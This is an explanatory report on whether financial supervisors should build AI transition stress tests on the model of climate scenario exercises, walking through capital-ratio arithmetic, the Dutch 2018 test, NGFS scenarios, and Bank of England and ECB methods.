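# Should Financial Regulators Run AI Transition Stress Tests Modelled on Climate Scenarios?

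## What financial stress tests do, and which AI shock is in question

A financial stress test calculates how much a bank, insurer or other financial firm would lose in a severe hypothetical scenario, and how much capital it would have left. Capital is the owners' funds, which absorb losses before the firm's creditors or policyholders lose anything. Central banks and financial supervisors have made stress tests a standard tool since the 2008 financial crisis. From about 2018 they adapted the tests to climate policy, to estimate how a move away from fossil fuels would affect lenders and investors. A similar test for artificial intelligence would start from a scenario in which AI spreads quickly, some workers lose income and some industries lose revenue, and would then trace the losses to their lenders. People disagree about whether regulators should run one, partly because "AI stress test"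 already refers to several quite different exercises.

### From scenario to capital ratio

Most stress tests use a deep recession as their scenario. The regulator specifies how variables such as unemployment, house prices, interest rates and share prices would move over several years, and models estimate the resulting losses on loans and securities. The legal scholar Kathryn Judge explains in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* that usually the regulator supplies the scenario, the bank supplies the data, and the regulator uses its own model to estimate how the bank would fare.

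Take a bank with 100 of risk-weighted loans and 12 of capital. (Regulators scale each loan by its riskiness, so a well-secured mortgage counts for less than an unsecured loan of the same size; here every loan counts in full.) Suppose that in the scenario one borrower in ten defaults, and that the bank gets back half of what each of them owed. Then:

- capital ratio before the shock: 12 / 100 = 12%
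- loan losses: 100 × 10% × 50% = 5
- capital ratio after the shock: (12 − 5) / 100 = 7%

A real test also credits the bank with the income it earns during the scenario, and recalculates the risk weights, which tend to rise in a recession. With 7%, the bank passes if the threshold is 6%. If the threshold is 8%, it is one percentage point short, and the regulator will usually make it build up capital by holding back dividends and share buybacks. The result is also very sensitive to the scenario. If one borrower in five defaults, losses come to 10 and the bank has 2 left. Much of the argument over AI scenarios is about inputs such as how many borrowers would default, which ones, and how much the lender would recover.

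US regulators ran the original tests in early 2009, in the middle of the crisis, so they could base the adverse scenario on hardships the economy was already going through. They could also be strict, because Congress had given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to recapitalise any bank that proved weak and could not raise the money from investors. Judge considers this backstop critical to the tests' credibility, since regulators hesitate to publish bad news about banks unless they have the means to contain the fallout. Anyone designing an AI scenario would have much less to draw on, because most of the hardships in question have not happened.

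The Bank of England uses the results of its Bank Capital Stress Test when it decides how much capital the largest UK banks must hold. It also runs exploratory exercises to learn about risks it does not yet understand well. These have no pass mark and no direct effect on capital requirements. Most climate exercises have been exploratory.

Tests also differ in who takes part. In a test of individual firms, the scenario fixes the conditions each bank faces. A system-wide exercise covers banks and non-banks together and examines how their reactions affect one another, for instance when many of them stop lending at the same time. The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) is a system-wide exercise in which 46 banks, insurers, pension funds, asset managers and other investors are taking part voluntarily. The Bank says it is not testing the solvency of any individual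 institution, and it plans to publish the final report in 2027. A call for an "AI stress test" could therefore mean a new hurdle for bank capital or a voluntary study of how lenders and investors would behave, and an argument for one does not automatically support the other.

### Three things called "AI stress testing"

The larger ambiguity concerns the shock itself. Three different events go under the same label:

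- An AI transition shock: AI works and spreads quickly, cutting incomes for some workers and revenues for some industries. Losses start with borrowers, such as a household that can no longer pay its mortgage after a redundancy, or a software company whose customers have switched to a cheaper AI product.
- An AI disappointment shock: AI earns less than investors expected, so share prices, investment and the debt behind them fall. Losses start with the owners of technology shares and with whoever lent the money for data centres.
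- A failure of AI used inside finance: trading agents all sell at once, attackers use AI to break into banks, or a supplier on which many firms depend goes down. Losses can start here even if AI has no effect on anyone's wages and the technology companies are thriving.

Supervisors have worked hardest on the disappointment shock and on AI inside finance. AI inside finance has produced the most conspicuous exercises, so it is easy to mistake for the subject of a transition test. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank of England plans to include a frontier AI scenario, meaning one about the most capable models, in its 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test. Participants will have to show how they would respond to an AI-related disruption and restore payments, account access and settlement, but the exercise does not cover household incomes.

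In trading, the worry is that AI agents built on similar models will react to the same news in the same way, which is known as herding. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her June 2026 speech *Agents of change* that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. The Bank is working with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, a body owned by central banks, to simulate which design choices make agents herd. Early results of such work suggest that the type of AI matters a good deal. In simulations reported in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), agents that learn by trial and error coordinated well but were prone to something like a bank run. Large language models were less prone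 to such runs, but their behaviour was varied and hard to predict. In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (2026), written for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Tobias Adrian calls for stress tests to capture the speed, scale and interaction of AI-based decisions. That would require a better model of markets, which an income scenario would not provide.

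More recently, cyber attacks have become the leading concern. Breeden called the jump in AI's hacking ability her "most proximate" concern for financial stability. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 88% of responding financial firms expected this jump to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the following two years, according to Business Quarter. The European Central Bank (ECB) gave euro area banks four months to submit plans for defending themselves against AI-enabled attacks, according to FStech's *ECB orders banks to prepare AI cyber defence plans*.

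Dependence on a few suppliers makes both problems worse. If most banks rent their models and computing from the same few companies, one outage or flaw reaches all of them. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) ranks this concentration second among the features of AI that can aggravate systemic risk, behind the difficulty of monitoring AI systems. The report was written for the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that oversees the financial system as a whole.

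Officials have also paid attention to the disappointment shock because the sums involved are large. In a June 2026 speech, *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, Adrian pointed out that the largest technology firms finance about half of their AI infrastructure investment in credit markets. Chips can become obsolete within a few years, while the debt that paid for them may run for longer. Adrian did not think the rise in share prices looked like a classic bubble so far, because earnings had kept up and investors were still telling strong firms from weak ones, but he worried about whether the profits would last. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that by November the Bank of England expected the largest data-centre companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the previous year's amount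 and around 8% of all issuance by investment-grade companies. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee described the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" in the November *Financial Stability Report* (2026). The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), from the same month, contains a similar warning about what would follow if news on AI adoption disappointed investors.

These texts give much less space to job losses and failing business models. Cecchetti and colleagues include a box on labour markets but concentrate on how AI changes the supply of financial services, which they regard as "the less speculative and more direct" effect. Adrian's June speech covered AI valuations and financial firms' use of AI, but not unemployment. Breeden named the spread of AI across sectors and tasks as one of four channels that will shape the transition, but her closing list of applications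 to watch consisted of cyber risk, agentic trading and agentic payments. In a statement that Breeden quotes in a footnote, the G7 leaders gave finance ministers and central bank governors a fairly loose mandate, asking them only to discuss the risks of AI "while considering implications for productivity and labour markets".

Some official work does address the transition shock. The ECB's November review includes a special feature on AI adoption in finance and the real economy, and EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) summarises the findings. According to the study, lenders are exposed through companies whose businesses AI is changing. Its indicator for identifying these companies showed that a sizeable share were exposed, mainly in information technology and finance. The indicator covers opportunities as well as risks, so a high reading does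 not mean that a company will struggle to repay its loans.

The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) comes closer to an AI transition stress test. In it, UK technology companies lose 20% of their revenue and half of their share value by the second year, partly because investors expect AI to disrupt software and service companies with weak competitive advantages. That disruption is one part of a transition shock. But the main event is a rupture in global trade, which makes energy and computer hardware scarce, so AI development slows and the gains from AI arrive later than expected. UK unemployment climbs to 7.5% because of the supply shock and a Bank Rate that peaks at 7%, not because AI replaces workers. Participants will learn something about how loans to software companies perform under stress, but little about what happens to lenders when AI succeeds.

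The Bank may go further in its next system-wide exercise. *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, named turmoil caused by AI as one option, but the Bank had made no decision as of October 2026. According to the report, officials are concerned about a valuation bubble, weak cyber defences and trading agents that cause a market meltdown. An exercise built around those concerns would still not test the transition shock.

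### Why the two economic shocks belong together

The case for copying the climate method rests on the AI transition shock, because that is the one that resembles a shift away from fossil fuels, in which a change in technology moves income from some borrowers to others. But the disappointment shock cannot be ignored, because either shock could cause the other. At the ECB's annual conference in Sintra in mid-2026, Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo told central bankers that AI would affect financial stability whether it "overdelivers" or "underdelivers" (Reuters, *Analysis-AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet*, 2026). The same article describes how success could turn into failure. If machines replaced workers on a large scale, unemployment would rise, households would have less to spend, and the resulting recession would undermine the case for the investment that produced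 the machines.

AI share prices can also fall before the technology displaces workers. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, reminded the conference that the internet proved better than anyone had imagined and that the dotcom bubble still happened. A fall in AI share prices would be weak evidence of whether the technology will later displace workers.

A fund that lends to both software companies and data-centre developers looks reasonably diversified if only one of the shocks can occur. Rapid AI progress hurts the software loans and supports the data-centre loans, while disappointment does roughly the reverse. But if a transition shock ends in a recession that also stops data-centre construction, the fund loses on both.

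There are three proposed answers. One is to run a separate exercise with its own AI scenario, as supervisors did for climate. The House of Commons Treasury Committee has called for AI-specific stress tests, though for "market shocks" and not specifically for lost incomes, as reported in Banking Exchange's *UK Regulators Warn AI Poses “Potentially Serious Harm” to Financial System*.

Another option is to widen existing tests, for example by adding a fall in professional employment or in software revenues to the usual recession. The Bank of England has leaned towards this option. It has said that it will include AI risks in future stress tests, according to MPA's *Bank of England to stress test AI risk to UK's financial system*. Breeden (2026) also denied that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach in a letter to the Committee, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*.

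The remaining option is to do neither. On this view, a severe recession scenario already includes enough unemployment and defaults to show whether banks can cope, whatever the cause, and a detailed AI scenario would add guesswork.

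## How supervisors built climate transition scenarios

An AI transition test modelled on the climate exercises would reuse their chain of calculations, which starts with a scenario about governments and technology and ends with a loss for each bank, insurer or pension fund. Supervisors already had most of this chain in models that estimate how a recession affects loan defaults and share prices. For climate, they added a first step that converts a policy or an invention into economic variables, and a method for varying the effects by industry.

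### The chain, step by step

The usual order is as follows, though some exercises skip a step or swap two of them.

1. A story about policy and technology. The supervisor decides what governments do about emissions, when they do it and which technologies arrive in the meantime. All of this is assumption. The story has to be severe and plausible, but nobody needs to say how probable it is.

2. A carbon price and an energy path. An integrated assessment model represents the economy, the energy system and the climate together. Given a limit on emissions, it looks for a cheap way to stay within it. The output is a path for coal, oil, gas and renewables, plus a carbon price, meaning the cost of cutting one more tonne of emissions. The price stands in for a mixture of taxes, subsidies, bans and efficiency rules. The model calculates it, but only after the modellers have assumed what batteries or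 carbon removal will cost in future. The choice of model matters too: Daumas (2022) found that estimated financial effects can differ significantly between integrated assessment models even when the scenario is the same.

3. Output by industry. A carbon price raises costs most for industries that emit a lot or buy from suppliers that do. Statisticians measure emissions, and they also compile input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. How much business an industry loses when its costs rise is partly estimated and partly assumed.

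4. A macroeconomic model. This produces GDP, inflation, unemployment, interest rates and share prices that are consistent with one another. Several climate exercises used NiGEM, a model of many countries maintained by Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research. Economists estimate the equations of such models from historical data, and then assume that the old relationships will hold in the scenario.

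5. Default probabilities and asset prices. Statistical models relate the chance that a company defaults to GDP, its share price and its credit rating. These links are estimates from past downturns. Applying them to a shock with a different cause is an assumption.

6. Losses at each firm. The supervisor, or the firm itself, applies the defaults and price changes to the loans, bonds and shares the firm holds. The holdings are recorded facts. Most exercises assume that the firm keeps them unchanged throughout the scenario.

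The best data therefore enter at the end of the chain, after the initial choices that mainly determine the size of the shock.

### The Dutch test of 2018

The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, ran one of the earliest complete transition tests and described it in unusual detail. In *An energy transition risk stress test for the financial system*, Vermeulen, Schets and colleagues (2018) built four scenarios by combining the yes-or-no answers to two questions, whether governments suddenly tighten emissions policy and whether clean energy technology suddenly improves.

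In the policy shock, governments around the world abruptly adopt measures that raise the price of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2) by $100. A natural disaster or a lost court case might prompt this. European emission permits cost about €25 a tonne at the time, and a commission of experts had recommended a carbon price of $40 to $80 by 2020, so $100 was high but not absurd. The team converted the carbon price into increases in the coal, oil and gas prices that NiGEM contains. Burning a barrel of oil emits 432 kg of CO2, so the price of a barrel rises by 0.432 × $100 = $43.20, from a baseline of $59.10. Getting the same energy from coal emits 653 kg, which adds about $65 to a baseline of $8.27. Coal therefore becomes almost nine times as expensive, while oil becomes less than twice as expensive.

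The technology shock is a breakthrough in generating and storing renewable energy, which doubles its share of the energy mix within five years. The team represented this by changing how the model describes production. By the end of the period, the same amount of energy requires 20% less fossil fuel, according to *The Heat is on*, a follow-up paper by Vermeulen, Schets and colleagues (2019). The breakthrough also makes old equipment worthless, so the team wrote off about 10% of the capital stock, which is the economy's machinery, buildings and other equipment. That figure combines facts and judgement. About 15% of the capital stock belonged to fossil-intensive industries, according to statistics. The team assumed that 40% of this would be lost, or 6% of the total, along with 5% of everything else, or about another 4%.

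The double shock combines the two. Carbon prices might speed up invention, or cheap clean energy might make strict policy easier to pass. The evidence was mixed, so the team simply assumed that both shocks happen at once.

In the confidence shock, governments do nothing and no breakthrough comes. Consumers, companies and investors grow nervous about what will eventually happen. The team lowered consumption by one percentage point a year relative to the baseline. It also added one percentage point to companies' cost of capital and one percentage point to the extra return that shareholders demand.

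NiGEM then produced these results, all relative to a baseline without the shock:

| Scenario | Lowest point of Dutch GDP | Dutch ten-year interest rate, year 1 | World share prices, year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy shock | −3.2% (year 2) | +1.0 percentage points | −5.3% |
| Technology shock | −1.0% (year 3) | +0.2 percentage points | −2.8% |
| Double shock | −4.0% (year 3) | +1.3 percentage points | −8.0% |
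| Confidence shock | −2.7% (year 2) | no change | −11.3% |

Share prices fall most in the confidence shock, even though nothing has happened to the energy system. In the technology shock, GDP is 1.6% above the baseline in the first year because companies rush to invest, falls below it in the second and third years because of the write-offs, and ends the fifth year 2% above it. Lenders can therefore lose money even though the economy ends up larger than in the baseline.

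All four scenarios run for only five years because the team wanted results that mattered to people already running financial firms. The emissions pathways that climate scientists use can extend to 2100, and they lack much of what a stress test needs, such as unemployment in each country. The Dutch test therefore has no integrated assessment model. In the 2019 paper, Vermeulen and colleagues explained that connecting climate models to the models banks use for credit risk was still difficult, so they put the carbon price straight into NiGEM. The drawback is that NiGEM was not designed for large structural changes in the economy.

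### Dividing the damage among industries

A carbon price hurts a power company more than a phone company, but NiGEM gives only one figure for the fall in world share prices. To estimate the fall for each of 56 industries, the Dutch team adapted a rule from the capital asset pricing model, a standard theory in finance that uses a number called beta to measure how strongly a share moves with the market. Their equivalent for transition shocks, the vulnerability factor, measures how hard a scenario hits an industry compared with the average industry. An industry with a factor of 2 loses twice as much as the average.

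They calculated the factors from embodied emissions, which are the CO2 released in making an industry's final products, including the CO2 released by its suppliers. For a carmaker, that means the emissions from producing steel and tyres as well as those from the assembly plant. In symbols, the rule is:

f_i = e_i / Σ(w_j e_j)

Here f_i is the vulnerability factor of industry i, e_i is its emissions intensity (embodied emissions per euro of value added), and w_j is industry j's share of the whole economy's value added. Value added is an industry's sales minus what it paid its suppliers. The sum over all industries is the economy's average emissions intensity, so each factor is an industry's intensity divided by that average.

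In an example with invented numbers, an economy has three industries and the macroeconomic model projects a 5% overall fall in share prices.

| Industry | Share of value added (w) | kg of CO2 per euro (e) | w × e | Factor (f) | Fall in share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.05 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 4.00 / 0.50 = 8.0 | 40% |
| Manufacturing | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.75 / 0.50 = 1.5 | 7.5% |
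| Services | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.4 | 2% |
| Whole economy | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 5% |

A pension fund with 20% of its shares in electricity, 20% in manufacturing and 60% in services would lose 8 + 1.5 + 1.2 = 10.7%. This is about twice the market's loss, because electricity companies make up four times as large a share of the fund's portfolio as of the market.

The weighted average of the factors is always 1, so the formula distributes the loss across industries without changing its total, which comes entirely from the macroeconomic model. If emissions doubled in every industry, every factor would stay the same. The calculation assumes that stock market value is spread across industries in the same proportions as value added, which is only roughly true.

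In the policy shock, utilities have by far the highest factor, 14.7. Multiplying this by the 5.3% fall in world share prices gives a 78% loss in their value. Makers of cement, glass and similar materials have a factor of 4.1, airlines 2.9 and telecommunications companies 0.2. Computer programming and legal and accounting services, which would be central to an AI scenario, both have a factor of 0.3.

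The team could not use the same factors for the technology shock, because cheap renewable energy takes customers from fossil fuel producers. They took the emissions that energy producers release when supplying other industries and reassigned half to mining, a quarter to petrochemicals and a quarter to utilities. This split is again a judgement. Mining's factor rises from 1.4 to 13.5 and petrochemicals' from 1.7 to 7, while utilities' falls slightly to 12.4. A coal mine, unlike a power company, cannot switch to wind and solar. The double shock uses the same factors as the technology shock. In the confidence shock every industry has a factor of 1, on the assumption that a general loss of confidence affects them all equally.

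The rule's results show its weaknesses. Proportional scaling evidently does not work well at the extremes. In the double shock, multiplying mining's factor of 13.5 by the market fall of 8% gives a loss of 108%, more than a shareholder can lose, and the study records 100%. Carmakers get a factor of only 1.2, even though a transition away from petrol would transform their business, because the calculation counts emissions from building a car but not from driving it. Farming's factor is only average because the calculation leaves out methane.

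### From industries to balance sheets

For shares, the loss is the fall in price. Bonds lose value in two ways. First, a rise in interest rates makes existing bonds less attractive. A bond with a duration of five years loses about 5% of its price when rates rise by one percentage point, which is roughly the rise in the policy shock. Second, investors demand extra interest from companies that have become more likely to default. The Dutch team estimated this likelihood with the central bank's existing model for testing banks, using the change in GDP, the fall in the industry's share prices, the bond's credit rating and the time left until repayment.

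The same model supplied the losses on corporate loans. The team added up five years of extra losses and assumed that banks would recognise them all at once, which makes the estimate for banks deliberately pessimistic.

They then applied these results to €2,256 billion of assets that three banks, 29 insurers and 50 pension funds held at the end of 2017. For bonds and shares, they had records of individual securities. Standard reports on corporate loans did not show the borrower's industry, so the central bank sent the banks a questionnaire. The team could not match about a quarter of the shares, mainly holdings in foreign investment funds, to an industry, so it gave them a factor of 1.

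The test left out mortgages and loans on commercial property because data on the energy efficiency of buildings was too limited. It also left out fire sales, in which firms that need cash sell assets at the same time and push prices down further. Even so, in the worst scenario banks lost 3% of the assets tested, pension funds 10% and insurers 11%.

Vermeulen and colleagues suggested that future tests might do better to calculate results for each industry first and add them up to get the macroeconomic effect. Their own test started with the macroeconomic effect and worked down to industries, so trouble in one industry could not spread to its suppliers and customers except through the fixed factors.

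### The NGFS scenarios

The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), the group of central banks and supervisors that coordinates work on climate risk, publishes a standard set of scenarios so that central banks' results can be compared. Climate researchers use three integrated assessment models to produce the paths for emissions, energy and carbon prices. GCAM has the finest industry detail of the three, according to *Climate investing* (Jondeau and Notter, 2025). The NiGEM model then supplies matching macroeconomic variables.

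The long-term scenarios fall into three main families:

- Orderly: governments act early and tighten policy gradually. In the scenario called Net Zero 2050, businesses have decades to replace equipment as it wears out.
- Disorderly: governments act late or inconsistently. In Delayed Transition, emissions have to fall faster because they started falling later, so the carbon price climbs steeply and companies abandon equipment that still works.
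- Continued warming, which the NGFS calls a "hot house world": in Current Policies, governments add nothing to existing measures. There is little transition risk, but heat, floods and storms do increasing damage.

The disorderly scenarios differ from the orderly ones because action is delayed. Warming depends on how much CO2 accumulates in the atmosphere. If total emissions must stay within a fixed budget, each year of delay uses up part of it and leaves less time to cut emissions.

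These scenarios span decades, but many corporate loans mature within a few years, and ordinary stress tests cover three to five years. In May 2025 the network added a set of short-term scenarios, which NGFS (2025) calls the first publicly available tool dedicated to analysing the near-term effects of climate policy and climate change on financial stability. The four scenarios run to 2030 (SDG News, *NGFS Launches Short-Term Climate Scenarios*, 2025).

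Two of the four scenarios show that a sudden transition reduces GDP more than a gradual one. In Highway to Paris, governments introduce ambitious policies early and gradually, and global GDP in 2030 is 0.4% below the baseline. In Sudden Wake-Up Call, the transition starts three years later and is too abrupt, and GDP is 1.3% below the baseline. The NGFS (2025), which published these figures in an infographic, recommends keeping the long-term scenarios for questions of strategy and structural change.

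According to Monasterolo (2025), in *Assessing the immediate climate financial risks in NGFS’ short-term scenarios*, supervisors wanted a shorter horizon because economic shocks can raise companies' probability of default within a few years and financial links can then spread the damage, so near-term results are the most useful for regulation. The network described the new scenarios as "particularly well-suited for climate stress-testing exercises", according to ESG Dive (2025). Four important users, the US Federal Reserve Board, the Treasury and two other American regulators, had already left the network in the first two months of the year.

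Seven years earlier, the Dutch team had chosen a five-year horizon for much the same reason. An AI exercise could start with a five-year horizon too, without first building scenarios that run to 2050.

### Thirty years at the Bank of England

The Bank of England used the long horizon for its exploratory exercise on climate in 2021. The Bank of England's *Key elements of the 2021 Biennial Exploratory Scenario* (2021) describes three scenarios, each lasting from 2021 to 2050 and each adapted from one of the NGFS scenarios named above:

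- Early Action: the carbon price in the UK and EU rises steadily from about $30 a tonne to just under $900 by 2050.
- Late Action: the price stays at $30 until 2030, then rises steeply to more than $1,000.
- No Additional Action: the price does not rise, and global warming reaches 3.3°C.

The Bank made some of its warming assumptions less realistic in order to learn more from the exercise. It brought forward conditions from the period 2050 to 2080 to model 3.3°C of warming by 2050, which is sooner than scientists expected. Delay would probably lead to more warming, but the Bank gave the Early Action and Late Action scenarios the same 1.8°C so that any difference in losses between them would come from the transition alone.

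The Late Action scenario has the sharpest economic shock. UK GDP falls about 8% below its path without climate risks, unemployment peaks at 8.5% and house prices drop by 19%. Around 1.5 million jobs disappear because workers from carbon-intensive industries cannot quickly find work elsewhere. The scenario therefore already included displaced workers, although carbon prices, rather than machines, displaced them.

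The scenario's effects also depend heavily on how the central bank responds. In the Dutch policy shock, higher energy prices push up inflation and the central bank raises interest rates. In Late Action, inflation goes above 4%, yet the Bank of England cuts its policy rate to 0.1% to support output. Both reactions are defensible, but borrowers with variable-rate loans would pay less interest under the second. The designers of an AI scenario would also have to choose how the central bank responds if AI lowered both employment and prices.

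For companies, the Bank published output paths for 59 industries instead of a single factor for each, because a path can show recovery. In Late Action, the output of electricity suppliers falls at worst 82% below its normal path but is only 27% below by 2050, because they switch to low-carbon power. Oil refining has the same initial fall but is still down 73% in 2050. For housing, the Bank wrote an explicit rule that from 2035 nobody can sell a home that cannot reach band E on the official A-to-G scale of energy efficiency. Lenders could look up the ratings of the homes they had lent against to see which mortgages were at risk.

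Seven banks, which accounted for about 70% of UK bank lending to households and businesses, took part along with the large life and general insurers. They estimated their own losses, which involved studying large corporate borrowers one by one, asking about their plans, and working out how the national and industry paths would affect each. The Bank of England's *The 2021 biennial exploratory scenario on the financial risks from climate change* (2021), a guidance document, set out how to approach each type of asset. Banks looked at losses on loans and ignored their trading portfolios. Insurers applied the future climate to their current investments and policies as if it had arrived overnight.

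Balance sheets generally stayed as they were at the end of 2020. A bank could not assume that it would stop lending to oil companies in 2028, and it could count a borrower's plans to cut emissions only if they were under way and very likely to succeed. The Bank wanted to test firms' existing business models rather than their promises to change them. It asked separately what firms would do in response, and planned a second round to explore how those responses might interact.

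The Bank of England's *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022) gave totals for the system. The Bank published no results for individual firms because the exercise was exploratory.

### The ECB's top-down alternative

The ECB did the calculations for its economy-wide climate stress test itself. The test, published in September 2021, covered more than four million companies worldwide and 1,600 euro area banks under three climate policy scenarios, according to LexBlog's *Firms and banks to benefit from early adoption of green policies* (2021). *ECB's economy-wide climate stress test*, by Alogoskoufis, Dunz and colleagues, describes how ECB staff combined climate and financial data on individual companies, modelled how each scenario would change the companies' risk of default, and traced the effects to the banks exposed to them.

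The Dutch test applied the same vulnerability factor to every utility, whether it burned coal or ran wind farms. The ECB avoided this major simplification by using data on individual companies. It could distinguish coal-burning utilities from wind farm operators, and a company with little debt from one that a modest rise in costs would push into default.

Parisi (2022), who worked at the ECB's climate change centre, classes the ECB's test as top-down and the Bank of England's as bottom-up in the slides *ECB Climate stress testing*. In a top-down test, the supervisor runs the same models for every bank, so any differences in results must come from the banks' loans. The supervisor can also include hundreds of small banks that could not do the modelling themselves. But it may miss things a lender knows about its customers, such as a contract that lets a factory pass higher energy costs on to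 buyers, and the banks learn little from a calculation they did not make.

A bottom-up test uses the banks' own knowledge and makes them learn to assess the risk, but its results are harder to compare. If one bank reports twice the losses of another, it may have riskier borrowers or may have made more pessimistic assumptions, and the supervisor has to find out which.

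## The case for a separate AI transition exercise

Supervisors built their climate models when most of the losses in question still lay in the future. People who want a separate AI exercise would like them to do the same again, for five reasons:

1. An AI transition shock could arrive before borrowers have repaid the loans they already have.
2. It would hit borrowers who look safe on past data.
3. No single supervisor sees all the exposures.
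4. Running an exercise builds data and skills before losses appear.
5. An exploratory exercise costs little.

Different people have made different parts of this argument. An academic economist has done most to explain how the shock would reach lenders, while Bank of England officials have defended system-wide exercises in general. The best-known call for an AI stress test came from a group of MPs who were concerned about a different shock.

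### What the Treasury Committee asked for

*Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published by the Treasury Committee on 20 January, calls for the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests. The Committee, which scrutinises Britain's financial regulators, wanted the tests to prepare firms for market shocks "triggered by automated systems", according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026). Meg Hillier, who chairs the Committee, was not confident that the financial system was ready for "a major AI-related incident", according to Claims Journal's *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount*.

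A shock of that kind starts inside finance and could happen without anyone first losing a job or missing a mortgage payment. The Committee therefore supports a dedicated AI stress test, but not specifically one that models lost incomes.

The evidence behind the recommendation was also about markets. In October 2025 an MP asked Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, whether the Bank had done any contingency planning for an AI-driven market crash. According to UK Parliament's transcript, Hall said the Bank had completed one system-wide exercise, which was not about AI, but could apply an AI-driven scenario to a future one. He said this "could be pretty valuable", but the Bank would first have to be able to think of a scenario.

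The Treasury responded to the Committee by appointing two "AI Champions" from Starling Bank and Lloyds Banking Group to help firms adopt AI safely. Two weeks later, a minister replied in writing to a question about AI-specific tests by pointing to the stress testing the Bank already does (Livermore, 2026, *Financial Services*).

### The shock and the life of a loan

The economist Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia is a clearer advocate for testing the income shock. In *Financial Stability Challenges in the Age of AI*, slides for a workshop of the European Systemic Risk Board, Korinek (2025) urged officials to plan for three scenarios: business as usual, a baseline in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives in about ten years, and a rapid scenario in which it arrives in one to five years. AGI here means AI that can perform essentially all economically valuable cognitive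 tasks. Korinek included the rapid scenario because leading AI researchers and the heads of AI companies were talking about such dates, but he did not give it a probability.

Korinek then traces how the effects of AGI would reach lenders. AI displaces workers, starting with those who do cognitive work, and revenue shifts suddenly from some companies to others. Governments collect less tax. Interest rates surge as output expands rapidly, whereas in most recessions central banks cut them. Someone with a variable-rate mortgage could therefore lose their job and face a higher monthly payment in the same year. Defaults rise among households, companies and governments, and political discontent makes these problems harder to manage.

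Korinek's exercise is scenario planning, which is looser than stress testing. Korinek asks what an organisation would need to understand better, and what it should do now, if it knew that AGI was one to five years away. The slides give no unemployment rate, fall in revenue or default rate, so a bank could not run them through its models. Someone would still have to build most of the chain from scenario to losses that supervisors built for climate.

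The scenarios' dates overlap with the terms of existing debts. A five-year business loan made in 2026 ends in 2031, after Korinek's rapid window, and a 25-year mortgage would also still be outstanding in the slower scenario. Even a small annual risk adds up over such periods. If the chance of a severe AI shock were 3% a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one would be about 14% over five years and 53% over 25.

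A lender can't count on getting out of a short loan before AI harms the borrower, because many indebted companies need a new loan to repay the old one. At a January 2026 hearing recorded in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Hall described highly indebted companies as vulnerable if debt markets shut. New lenders could turn away a software company because they expect AI to ruin it, even if it hasn't yet lost any customers.

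The main objection is that there is little sign of the shock so far. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in September 2026 that AI had not yet had a material effect on the labour market, though he still wanted governments and businesses to prepare (Campbell, 2026, *Barr: 'now is the time' to prepare for AI-driven job losses*). Liz Oakes, another external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, said at the January hearing that it was "far too early" to know which parts of the economy AI would affect most.

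Neither remark makes the shock implausible. The Dutch carbon price shock was also far from the conditions of its day. But a war or a government debt crisis is plausible too. The timing argument shows that an AI scenario is worth testing, but not that it should come before the others. Oakes's doubt is a greater difficulty for anyone designing the test, because a scenario has to specify which industries lose.

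### Borrowers who look safe

Lenders judge borrowers largely by how similar people and companies have behaved. Well-paid professionals have usually repaid their mortgages, and a software company with long-standing subscribers has a steady income to cover its interest. If AI displaces cognitive workers first, as Korinek expects, some of the borrowers with the best records would be among those most at risk.

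They could also fail together. Hall gave the Treasury Committee an example from the 2008 crisis. Banks had packaged mortgages from different parts of the United States into securities, which earned high credit ratings because the ratings assumed a low default correlation, meaning that borrowers were unlikely to default together from a common cause. Hall said the correlation then went from very low to very high as borrowers all over the country got into the same trouble. The investors who lost most had not realised how much depended on that correlation.

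The effect can be large even when no individual loan looks riskier. Suppose a lender has 100 loans, each with a 2% chance of default. If the borrowers fail independently, the chance of ten or more defaults is about 1 in 29,000. Now suppose there is a 5% chance of a shock that raises every borrower's default risk to 21%, and that the risk is otherwise 1%. Each loan still has a 2% chance of default overall (0.05 × 21% + 0.95 × 1%), but the chance of ten or more defaults is now about 1 in 20.

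Hall told this story to explain how firms can misunderstand the AI models they use, and did not apply it to jobs. But the Bank of England has made the same point about lending. In its December 2025 *Financial Stability Report*, it wanted investors in private markets, where companies borrow and raise capital away from public exchanges, to consider scenarios in which correlations and losses move outside historical norms. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, gave firms similar advice that month.

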